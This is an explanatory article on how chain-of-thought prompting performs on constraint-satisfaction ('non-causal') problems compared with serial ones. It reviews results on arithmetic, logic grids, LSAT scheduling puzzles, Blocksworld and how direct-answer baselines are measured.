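# Chain-of-thought prompting on constraint-satisfaction and other non-causal problems

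## Serial problems, constraint problems and what non-causal reasoning means

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) named the method and tested it on arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and small symbol-manipulation exercises, where it often helped a great deal. Most of those problems unfold one step after another. In a timetabling problem or a Sudoku, many conditions have to hold at once, and the problem statement doesn't indicate where to begin. Writing out steps helped the early models much less on problems of this kind.

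### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the end, and the model starts again with the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token:

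$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends only on the tokens to its left, which is why people call this left-to-right, or autoregressive, generation. The model cannot change a token once it has written it, though it can write later that an earlier line was wrong.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Start with 7, add 5, double the result, subtract 4. Reply with the number only." It has to produce 20 without writing any steps first, which is a direct answer. If the last instruction is instead "Show each step, then give the number," the model first writes that 7 plus 5 is 12, that twice 12 is 24, and that 24 minus 4 is 20. When it gives its answer, the 12 and the 24 are part of the text it is working from.

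Wei and colleagues used worked examples rather than an instruction like the one in this prompt. In their illustration, the prompt contains a solved problem about tennis balls, followed by a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the solved problem included only the answer, the model replied 27. When it also included the working, the model wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and 3 plus 6 is 9, which is correct.

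*CausalFlip* (2026), a paper on how well language models judge cause and effect, treats the model's output as a single sequence $z=[s;y]$, where $s$ is the reasoning steps and $y$ is the answer that follows them. In a direct answer, $s$ is empty.

### Serial problems

The sum above is a serial problem, meaning that a solver works through it in a known order and each step uses earlier results. The order is part of the question, so subtracting 4 first, then doubling, then adding 5 would be a different question, with the answer 11.

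Serial problems also occur outside arithmetic. In one of the exercises that Wei and colleagues set, a coin starts heads up, one person flips it and another leaves it alone, and the model has to work out whether it is still heads up. Each step depends only on which way the coin lies and what the next person does. A serial problem can be very long, and a model can make a mistake at any step, but the solver never needs a result from a later step. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, connect the value of written steps with this sort of structure, where a problem splits into a sequence and the next step is easy to learn to predict.

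### Constraint problems, and a guest list worked through

A constraint problem, or constraint-satisfaction problem, consists of unknowns, a set of possible values for each, and conditions on which values may go together. A solution gives every unknown a value so that all the conditions hold at once. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006), a handbook chapter on how computers solve such problems, gives the example of a university's exam schedule. The unknowns are the time and place of each exam. No room may hold more students than it has seats, and no student may have two exams at the same time. The order in which these conditions are listed does not change the problem.

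A smaller case is easier to follow to the end. A host is deciding which of four people to invite, Ann, Bob, Cy and Dee, and everyone invited will come. There are four unknowns with two possible values each, so sixteen possible guest lists, and four conditions:

1. If Ann comes, Bob comes.
2. If Bob comes, Cy comes.
3. Ann and Cy will not both come.
4. Ann or Dee must come.

The host begins with Ann, who is first on the list. Choosing her looks good because it breaks no condition and satisfies condition 4. Condition 1 then requires Bob, and condition 2 requires Cy, but condition 3 forbids having Ann and Cy in the same room. Bob and Cy were added only because of Ann, so the host has to undo the choice of Ann.

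With Ann off the list, condition 4 requires Dee. Conditions 1 and 3 now hold whether or not Bob and Cy are invited, and condition 2 rules out only inviting Bob without Cy. Three guest lists work: Dee alone, Dee with Cy, and Dee with both Bob and Cy.

The host used constraint propagation to get from Ann to Bob and from Bob to Cy. This means deducing forced values, or ruling values out, from the conditions and the values fixed so far. In a numerical example from Rossi and colleagues, $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 1 or 2 and must add up to 1. Neither can be 2, so a program can rule out that value before trying any. Giving up on Ann was backtracking, which means undoing a guess that led to a contradiction and trying another.

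The host had to guess because no single condition rules out any value for any guest. If Ann comes, for example, condition 1 can be satisfied by Bob coming too and condition 3 by Cy staying at home, while condition 4 holds whatever Dee does. Rossi and colleagues call such a problem arc consistent, meaning that for each condition taken singly, each value has some partner that makes the condition true. Propagation that checks one condition at a time therefore eliminates nothing at the start, even though Ann is in none of the three lists that work. Ruling her out requires combining conditions 1, 2 and 3.

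A more careful host could have combined the conditions in advance. Conditions 1 and 2 together mean that if Ann comes, Cy comes, which condition 3 rules out. So Ann is out, Dee is in, and the host has nothing to undo. The guest list therefore does have a good order of steps, but unlike in the sum, the question doesn't give it. The host has to consider three conditions together to find out that Ann is the person to settle first. In a large problem, finding such an order can take about as much work as finding the answer.

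When backtracking is unavoidable, it matters how far back to go. Suppose the host had settled on Ann, then Dee, before working out what Ann's coming entailed. The simplest form of backtracking undoes the latest free choice, Dee, but Bob, Cy and the same contradiction then turn up again. A better method traces the contradiction to the choice that caused it and returns directly to Ann. Rossi and colleagues call this backjumping. They also describe other techniques, such as recording failed combinations to avoid retrying them, or dealing first with the unknown that has the fewest values left. Conventional solvers, programs that search for values meeting formally stated conditions, combine such techniques with propagation after every guess.

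Suppose a language model has to answer the guest list problem directly, name by name, starting with Ann. It must first write that Ann stays at home, but the reason depends on what would happen to Bob and Cy, and it has written nothing about them yet. A model that writes out steps first can put Ann on the list, run into the contradiction, write that Ann cannot come after all, and carry on from there. Left-to-right generation therefore allows backtracking, because a later line can override a mistaken one that remains in the text. Only experiments can show whether a given model does this.

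### What "non-causal" means

Some researchers call problems like the guest list non-causal, but the literature on language models has no settled definition of the term.

In one common usage, "causal" describes the order in which things depend on one another, not causes in the world. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, uses "causal language model" for a model that estimates the probability of each token from the tokens before it. Engineers likewise call a filter causal if its output at any moment depends on no later input. By extension, a problem is non-causal if its earlier parts depend on later ones. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, where they describe the constraints of Sudoku as "inherently non-causal and multi-directional".

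Non-causal reasoning here means reasoning in which the parts of an answer depend on one another, so no left-to-right order suits it. Whether Ann can come depends on Cy, and vice versa. In the sum, the 24 depends on the 12, but not the reverse. Problems can be non-causal to different degrees. An easy Sudoku may yield one forced digit after another without guessing, so it also has an order, but that order jumps around the grid and differs from puzzle to puzzle.

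None of this concerns reasoning about cause and effect, such as whether a drug cured a patient. The two meanings of "causal" can classify the same task in opposite ways. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper on causal inference, gives the sum of the costs of two paths as its example of a "non-causal" query. That is a serial problem, and the paper calls it non-causal only because it involves no cause or effect. *CausalFlip* also uses "causal" in the cause-and-effect sense when it criticizes chain-of-thought reasoning as correlational rather than causal.

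Sudoku has been called both causal and non-causal. *C$^2$DLM* (2025), which builds causal relations between concepts into a language model, lists Sudoku among tasks with "explicit causal structures" because the values in a cell's row, column and box determine its digit. Wang and colleagues call the puzzle non-causal with the same dependencies in mind, so the two papers disagree only about what "causal" means.

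*Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language* (2024) uses a related term, "non-linear reasoning", for problems whose solver must trace several possibilities and return to them. One of its puzzles states that four people stand between Bob and Alex in a line. Bob may be on the left or on the right, so a solver has to consider both cases until another clue rules one out. The models in that study considered only the case with Bob on the left.

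### The problems that researchers use as tests

Experiments on constraint problems often reuse a few puzzles. One is the logic grid, also known as the zebra or Einstein puzzle, in which the solver assigns attributes such as drinks and house colours to positions in a row. *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (2026) includes two typical clues. In one, the orange juice drinker lives next door to the coffee drinker, on the left. In the other, the beer drinker is somewhere to the left of the indigo house. In a row of five houses, the orange juice clue leaves four possible pairs of positions and the beer clue leaves ten, so a single clue rarely determines any position.

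A Sudoku puzzle is a partly filled 9 × 9 grid in which every row, every column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. To give the puzzle to a language model, researchers have to turn the grid into a line of text. *Variational Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) flattens it into a sequence of 81 digits, which leaves two vertically adjacent cells nine places apart.

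In a crossword, the unknowns are the slots, the values are words, and the conditions are that crossing words have the same letter where they meet. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* includes an exercise on a miniature crossword with three words across and three down, each three letters long and taken from a list of forty.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, the solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The first step, dividing 8 by 3, looks like a poor idea until the last step. The game has fewer interlocking conditions than the other puzzles, but in all of them the player cannot judge the first move until the end.

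Graph colouring means giving each point in a set one of a fixed number of colours so that points connected by a line have different colours. Maps are the familiar case, and the lecture slides *Constraint Satisfaction Problems* use the states and territories of Australia. That map is easy to colour with three colours because South Australia borders all the other mainland regions on it. Once South Australia and Western Australia have colours, propagation fixes the rest of the mainland without further guessing.

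Satisfiability, or SAT, is the most general of these tests. It asks whether true/false values exist that make a logical formula true. The guest list is a SAT problem. If A stands for "Ann comes" and so on, it becomes (not A or B) and (not B or C) and (not A or not C) and (A or D). Each bracket, called a clause, mentions two people, so this is a 2-SAT problem, which computers solve quickly at any size. If each clause mentions three, the problem is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

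A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly and if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) points out that either all NP-complete problems have fast methods or none of them does. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Colouring a map with three colours is NP-complete, and so are constraint problems in general. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) illustrates the gap between finding and checking answers with Sudoku, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check.

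"Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes less than exponential time but is still not fast in this sense. NP-completeness also describes how the time needed for the hardest cases grows as problems get larger, and the puzzles in these experiments are mostly small. An ordinary program with propagation and backtracking solves a 9 × 9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second, so NP-completeness alone cannot explain why a language model fails at one.

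## What chain-of-thought prompting gained in 2022, and how the gain is measured

Researchers measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by asking a model the same questions twice, once with a chain-of-thought prompt and once with a prompt for a direct answer. The gain is the first accuracy minus the second, in percentage points, so a model that gets 55% right with written steps and 20% right without them has a gain of 35 points. The direct-answer accuracy is called the baseline, and it has turned out to be the harder of the two to measure correctly.

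### The 2022 experiments

Wei and colleagues changed the prompt without retraining any model. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight word problems with worked solutions before the test question. For comparison, they prompted for direct answers using the same problems with only the final number of each solution. They tested five families of models, ranging in size from about 350 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 540 billion for Google's PaLM.

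The gains were largest on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems. PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of them with standard prompting and 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, a gain of 39.0 points. OpenAI's Codex went from 19.7% to 63.1%, and the largest GPT-3 model from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models did not benefit. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters dropped from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Wei and colleagues found that the smaller models wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another.

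The gain also depended on the number of steps in a problem. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-operation problems with or without chain-of-thought prompting. On multi-step problems from the same collection, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Besides the coin exercise, Wei and colleagues had the models join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters, from 5.8% to 77.5% on the letters and from 49.0%, about what guessing would give, to 99.6% on the coin. Both problems are purely serial, and the worked examples contain the whole procedure, so the model only has to repeat it with new names. Longer names still caused errors. PaLM 540B was almost perfect on two-word names like those in its examples, but got only 63.0% of four-word names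 right.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the steps themselves. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote the steps first. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. The gain therefore doesn't come from the extra length, or from knowledge that writing an explanation might help the model recall. To get the gain, the model has to write the intermediate results before it gives its answer.

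Results can vary a good deal with how the examples are written. LaMDA scored 99.6% on the coin exercise with one co-author's worked examples and 71.4% with another's. In a preliminary test, two co-authors could not write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples that got it to do so perfectly. A poor result on a new kind of problem may therefore be due to a poor prompt.

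Based on these results, Wei and colleagues expected the method to help most when the task is challenging and needs several steps, the model is large, and direct answers improve little as models grow. PaLM on GSM8K meets all three conditions. None of them concerns whether the steps have a known order, and a hard Sudoku meets the first as easily as a word problem does. Their tests couldn't have exposed the difference between these two kinds of problem, because none of the tasks asked for values that satisfy many interlocking constraints at once.

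BIG-Bench Hard, which Suzgun and colleagues put together later in 2022, came closer. It consists of 23 of the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), a study of prompts whose worked examples contain faulty reasoning, Suzgun and colleagues dropped every task on which the best reported model had already beaten the average human rater, along with tasks that were too small or too awkward to score.

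In one of the remaining tasks, several people swap objects in a stated order, and the model must work out who ends up with what. This is a serial problem, like the coin exercise but longer. Another task, logical deduction, gives clues about the relative positions of several objects and asks for their order. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as reasoning about "relational constraints among multiple entities", which makes it a small constraint problem. The overall BIG-Bench Hard score averages over both kinds of problem, so a gain in that score doesn't show which kind produced it.

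### Which tasks gain

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled published comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that made such comparisons, 1,218 in total. When a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They excluded methods that call the model many times, such as tree of thoughts, and systems that pass part of the work to other software.

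The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them. Sprague and colleagues did not count that difference as a success, since writing steps takes more computation.

They then tested 14 models, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. Each figure below is an average over the 14 models, using prompts that contain an instruction but no worked examples.

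| Type of task | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic, including formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (reading, inference, informal puzzles) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Chain-of-thought prompting improved results on logic problems in both the published papers and the new runs. The average on BIG-Bench Hard, which Sprague and colleagues counted as symbolic, rose from 50.3% to 65.6%. These results count against the claim that the method works for arithmetic but fails for logic puzzles.

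Part of the explanation is that "logic" covers very different kinds of work. In the survey of papers, the logical category includes syllogisms and chains of deduction as well as puzzles. ContextHub, one of the datasets in the new runs, mostly requires the model to apply stated rules to stated facts. Such problems are classed as logic, but they can often be solved one inference after another, which makes them serial problems.

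The study's best evidence on a purer constraint problem comes from scheduling puzzles in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In one, six of eight students will give reports over three days, two a day. George can report only on Tuesday. Neither Olivia nor Robert can report in the afternoon. If Nina reports on Monday or Tuesday, Helen and Irving must both report the next day. The model has to choose among five possible timetables, so guessing would give 20%. On these puzzles the 14 models averaged 25.9% with direct answers and 28.0% with steps. Sprague and colleagues classed the puzzles as soft reasoning, so this gain of 2.1 points does not lower the figure in the table's symbolic row.

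Their paper reprints part of one attempt at that puzzle, by Llama 3.1 70B. The model listed the conditions correctly, including the one about Olivia and Robert. It then wrongly concluded that the first timetable, in which Robert reports on Monday afternoon, didn't directly violate any of them. The model made this mistake even though it didn't have to search for a timetable, since the question supplies the candidates and each one only needs checking against four rules.

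Showing the models three solved puzzles with their steps didn't help either. The gain on the LSAT puzzles, averaged over the ten models Sprague and colleagues tested this way, stayed close to zero.

Results on another set of puzzles, about allocating people to jobs, show that the benefit can depend heavily on the prompt. When simply told to reason step by step, the models did slightly worse than with direct answers, at 53.3% against 56.0%. With one worked example, Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.2% with steps and 63.6% without, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 90.0% and 54.4%. Not every model benefited, and Qwen 2 72B did worse with steps. Sprague and colleagues' explanation is that the last stage of the solution is hard to follow from the instructions but clearer in the example. If so, the example supplied a procedure to follow from beginning to end, which constraint problems usually lack.

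#### The equals sign

Sprague and colleagues also looked for a feature of individual questions that would predict a gain, using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and MMLU Pro, a harder version. The best predictor they found was an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Only about a tenth of MMLU questions met this criterion, but they accounted for 94% of the total gain on MMLU for Llama 3.1 70B.

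That figure is near the top of the range. For the typical model the share was about 60% on MMLU and nearly 90% on MMLU Pro, and for Llama 2 7B on MMLU it was only 10%. The finding is good evidence that the gain on general knowledge tests comes mostly from calculation. It has little bearing on clue puzzles, whose solutions may contain no equations. It also can't be used to decide beforehand whether to ask for steps, because the equals sign may appear only in the steps.

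#### The comparison with a solver

To find out what the steps contribute, Sprague and colleagues separated setting up a problem from carrying out the solution. A model first translated the question into a formal specification, a short Python program for arithmetic or a set of logical formulas for logic. It then gave the answer at once, worked through the specification step by step, or passed it to conventional software. For the logic questions, that software was Z3, which searches for values that satisfy logical formulas.

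On the easier deductive questions in ContextHub, Llama 3.1 70B scored 50.0% when it answered directly and 53.5% when it wrote a specification of the problem and then answered at once. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting raised the score to 67.5%, and using the Z3 solver raised it to 91.7%. Writing the specification added little by itself. Most of the gain came from working through the problem, which the solver did better than the model.

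The solver was not always more accurate than written steps. On GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy, running the Python program scored 94.4% and written steps 96.1%. On a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the program scored 68.0% and written steps 47.8%. On FOLIO, a set of logic questions in ordinary English, Z3 scored 70.0% and written steps 72.4%, but about a sixth of the model's specifications would not run, and Sprague and colleagues used a random guess for those questions. They concluded that chain-of-thought prompting is a poor substitute for a solver but works on any kind of question.

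### Requested and forced answers

All these gains rest on the assumption that a direct answer contains no reasoning. But many recent models write out intermediate steps even when asked for only the answer. A model asked to start with 7, add 5, double the result, subtract 4 and reply with only the number may first write out the 12 and the 24. One model, asked to divide 10 by 2/3 and give only the final answer, began by explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and went on for 84 tokens.

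Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons that used a direct answer as the baseline. In 16 of them, the model was free to reason in writing before it answered. The baseline prompts in those 16 asked for the final answer, showed examples with answers alone, or just posed the question.

Ariel and colleagues call this a requested baseline. In their alternative, a forced baseline, the evaluator writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and lets the model add at most 16 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning steps.

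Ariel and colleagues compared the two on 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters and any built-in reasoning mode turned off. When asked for the final answer without working, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long replies a third of the time. Some long replies only restated the question, but in a sample, 63% of the long replies to GSM8K questions contained a real step towards the answer, compared with at most 1% of short replies.

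The steps in these supposedly direct answers raised the scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the long answers to requests for a direct answer were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced direct answers to the same questions and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers.

The effect on the measured gain follows from simple algebra. Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, $F$ its accuracy under the forced baseline and $R$ its accuracy under the requested baseline. Let $w$ be the share of its requested answers that run long. If long answers score about as well as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones about as well as forced answers, then

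$$R \approx wC+(1-w)F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C-R \approx (1-w)(C-F).$$

If a model already reasons on half the questions without being prompted to, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting will appear about half as large as it would against a baseline without reasoning.

The clearest case is Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. It was the most accurate model they tested on both mathematics sets. On MATH-500, it gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting against its requested answers and 16.0 points against its forced ones. When asked for the answer alone, it had written long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of $0.21 \times 16.0$, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The smaller gain understates how much the model relies on written steps, because it was usually writing them in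 both conditions.

Models differ in how often they reason unprompted, so the choice of baseline also changes which of them seem to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of the 29 models to see which gained more. Switching the baseline reversed the answer for about a fifth of the pairs on each of the two mathematics sets, and for slightly fewer, 18%, on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the prompt's wording or layout with the baseline fixed reversed far fewer.

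The choice of baseline also changes some published conclusions. Wei and colleagues, and later Suzgun and colleagues, reported that larger models gain more. Ariel and colleagues checked that claim in eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series under the requested baseline but only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't bias results in a single direction that a reader could easily correct for.

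The forced baseline also has faults. Starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disrupt some models, so a wrong forced answer doesn't always mean that the model needed steps. Length is also only a rough guide to reasoning, and the correction by $w$ failed on questions whose answers are often long names. Ariel and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline to match the use. A company that will ask a model for the final answer should measure the gain against that same request. The forced baseline is better for testing whether written steps help with a given kind of problem, because replies in the requested baseline may already contain steps.

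#### What this does to the earlier results

The 2022 gains probably hold up fairly well, although Wei and colleagues' baseline, which showed models examples with answers alone, is one that Ariel and colleagues count as unconstrained. In the 2026 experiments, five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, apparently because the models copied the format. The 2022 models are also unlikely to have written long solutions after seeing eight examples with only answers, and PaLM's score of 17.9% on GSM8K suggests that it was not working through the problems.

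Sprague and colleagues checked where in each reply the answer began. In the runs without worked examples, for every model and dataset they list, the answer began on average within about 70 characters when the model was asked to answer directly, and after several hundred or more when it was asked to reason in steps. Unprompted reasoning therefore probably did not distort their own results on 14 models much either. Their pooled figures from 110 papers are less reliable, because each paper used its own baseline, and unprompted reasoning in any of those baselines would make the average gain too small.

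### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long reasoning without being asked, so a prompt that asks for steps adds little. Ariel and colleagues list several published measurements of this, including a 2025 report on the decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times under each condition and found that the prompt still helped ordinary models, especially older and smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models. Ariel and colleagues point out that the result for ordinary models rests on requested baselines, so some of the newer models that seemed not to need the prompt may have been reasoning already.

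Cheng and colleagues (2025) also found that, for strong models, adding worked examples to a prompt is no better than simply telling the model to think step by step. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that examples in the prompt consistently made its reasoning model R1 perform worse. Preet and colleagues (2026) found that prompting techniques brought small gains, while turning on a model's reasoning mode added 2.1 to 12.7 points, depending on the model. Prompting can therefore add almost nothing even when a model benefits substantially from written reasoning.

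A small gain on constraint problems has at least two possible explanations. The written steps may not help, as seems to be the case with the LSAT puzzles, or the model may have taken the same steps in its "direct" answer. Accuracy with the steps written out helps to separate the two, because it doesn't depend on the baseline. The models in Sprague and colleagues' study got 28.0% of the LSAT puzzles right this way, which is low however the baseline was obtained. Where accuracy is high and the gain is small, the first thing to check is how the researchers obtained the direct answers and how often those answers were long.

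That check is becoming more necessary. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer allow reasoning to be switched off. To get a direct answer from one of these models, an evaluator must either ask for one, which may not work, or write the beginning of the answer for the model.

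## Prompted models on logic grids, planning and graph colouring, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024 several groups tested chain-of-thought prompting on problems with many interacting conditions, using GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models of the time. Their results became the main evidence against using the method on such problems. Newer models have since overtaken all of these models. One of the test problems was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks from a 2023 planning competition, more than Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won one of the competition's tracks. The older studies still help identify which features of a problem caused prompted models to fail.

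### Computation graphs and the logic grid

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) wanted a measure of difficulty that would work across different kinds of problem. They drew a computation graph of a fixed procedure for solving each problem. Each node is a value the procedure produces, with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it.

One of the paper's examples is 7 × 49. In a slightly simplified version of its graph, the inputs are 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and putting the 3 after it gives 343. The graph has nine nodes, and its longest path, from 7 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343, has four arrows.

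The length of that longest path is the graph's depth, which represents the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. Dziri and colleagues define width as the most common distance between a node and its nearest input. It is meant to reflect how many values a solver has to keep track of at once.

They tested three tasks. The first was multiplication of numbers with up to five digits. The second was to choose numbers from a list so that no two chosen numbers are neighbours and the total is as large as possible. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. The rule about neighbours makes this look like a constraint problem, but a technique called dynamic programming solves it in a known order, starting from the end of the list. If $a_i$ is the number at position $i$ and $d_i$ is the best total available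 from that position onwards, then

$$d_i=\max(d_{i+1},\; a_i+d_{i+2},\; 0).$$

The solver either skips the number or takes it and skips the next one. Each step uses only earlier results, so the problem is serial.

The third task was the logic grid. The inputs are the clues, and each later node is a partly filled grid. The procedure fills whichever cell needs the fewest clues. In one puzzle with three houses, Arnold lives in the third house, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis and soccer fans live next door to each other. Basketball therefore can't be in the middle house, and since Arnold has the third, Eric must have the first. The remaining clues, about cars, then settle the other cells one at a time. The procedure combines clues when it has to but never guesses.

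Without worked examples, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to about zero on the large ones. Examples that gave only answers barely helped the models on multiplication and the list problem, and didn't help on the logic grid. When the examples included written steps, GPT-4 did better at most problem sizes on all three tasks, but this gain shrank to nothing as the problems grew.

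Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on the tasks themselves, to test whether the models had simply not seen enough of them. One version learned from questions and answers, including about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and another from questions with every step written out. Both were almost perfect on problems of the sizes they had trained on, which for logic grids meant up to four houses with four attributes, but failed on larger ones. Training on multiplication for far longer, at a cost of \$50,000 for the answers-only version and \$40,000 for the version with steps, did not fix the failure on larger problems.

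Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched new problems to fragments of computations from their training data. In multiplication and the list problem, the fragments needed for problems the models solved had appeared in the training data more often than those needed for problems they got wrong. The written steps did not reliably show how a model got its answer. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed steps with at least one error.

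They also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. Let $s_n$ be the probability that the result is right after $n$ steps, $\epsilon$ the chance of a mistake in any one step, and $c$ the most that luck can contribute to turning a wrong result back into a right one. Then

$$s_n\le(1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1}).$$

If $c$ is zero and the model makes a mistake in 2% of steps, the result after 50 steps is right at most 36% of the time, since $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$. The argument depends on $c$ being small. It assumes that a model cannot notice and fix a mistake, which was roughly true of prompted models in 2023. The argument also applies to any long chain of steps, whether or not the problem's conditions interact.

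In *Faith and Fate*, accuracy collapsed on multiplication and the list problem, which are both serial, just as it did on the logic grid. The paper is therefore strong evidence that these models failed on problems larger than those they had learned from, but weak evidence that interacting conditions were the cause. *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (2024) tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 on 274 logic grid puzzles and found that existing prompting methods for better reasoning did not improve performance.

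### Blocksworld with more and less specific prompts

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, asked how closely the worked examples in a prompt have to resemble the problem. In Blocksworld, the solver must write a plan, a list of moves that turns a starting arrangement of blocks into a goal arrangement. Each move shifts one block, which must have nothing on top of it. A program then checks whether every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal.

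Most of the tests used the simplest version of the puzzle, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack of 3 to 20 blocks in a stated order. The stacking prompts showed examples of stacks of two and three blocks. The results table gives the percentage of 261 such problems that each model solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
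| The problem and "let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| General Blocksworld examples, plans only | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| General examples that justify every move | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Examples of a procedure for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking examples, plans only | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Stacking examples with reasoning | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps, without showing it any examples of such steps, raised its score by only about one point. Examples that explained why each move was legal, in a format that would suit any planning problem, did little better. Stacking examples that included reasoning raised GPT-4's score by about 50 points over the same kind of examples without reasoning.

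Stechly and colleagues write that only the most specific prompt came near this improvement, but their figures don't quite support that. The prompt giving a procedure for any Blocksworld problem (put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal) also took GPT-4 to 51.3%, and it did better than the stacking prompt with Claude 3 Opus. The prompts that worked were those that supplied a complete procedure, and one of these was fairly general.

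Their other main finding is harder to dispute. Accuracy fell quickly with every prompt once the stacks were taller than those in the examples. It fell even when the goal was always to stack the blocks in alphabetical order, so the model only had to put B on A, C on B and so on. Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several chains, made the results worse. A conventional planner solved every problem.

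This study shows that a model can fail to continue a simple procedure, even when its prompt spells it out. People often cite the study as evidence that language models cannot plan, but stacking blocks from the table is hardly planning, since the goal lists the blocks in the order in which to stack them. It is a serial problem by the definition used here. The general version of Blocksworld also has a known order of work if the plan need not be the shortest possible.

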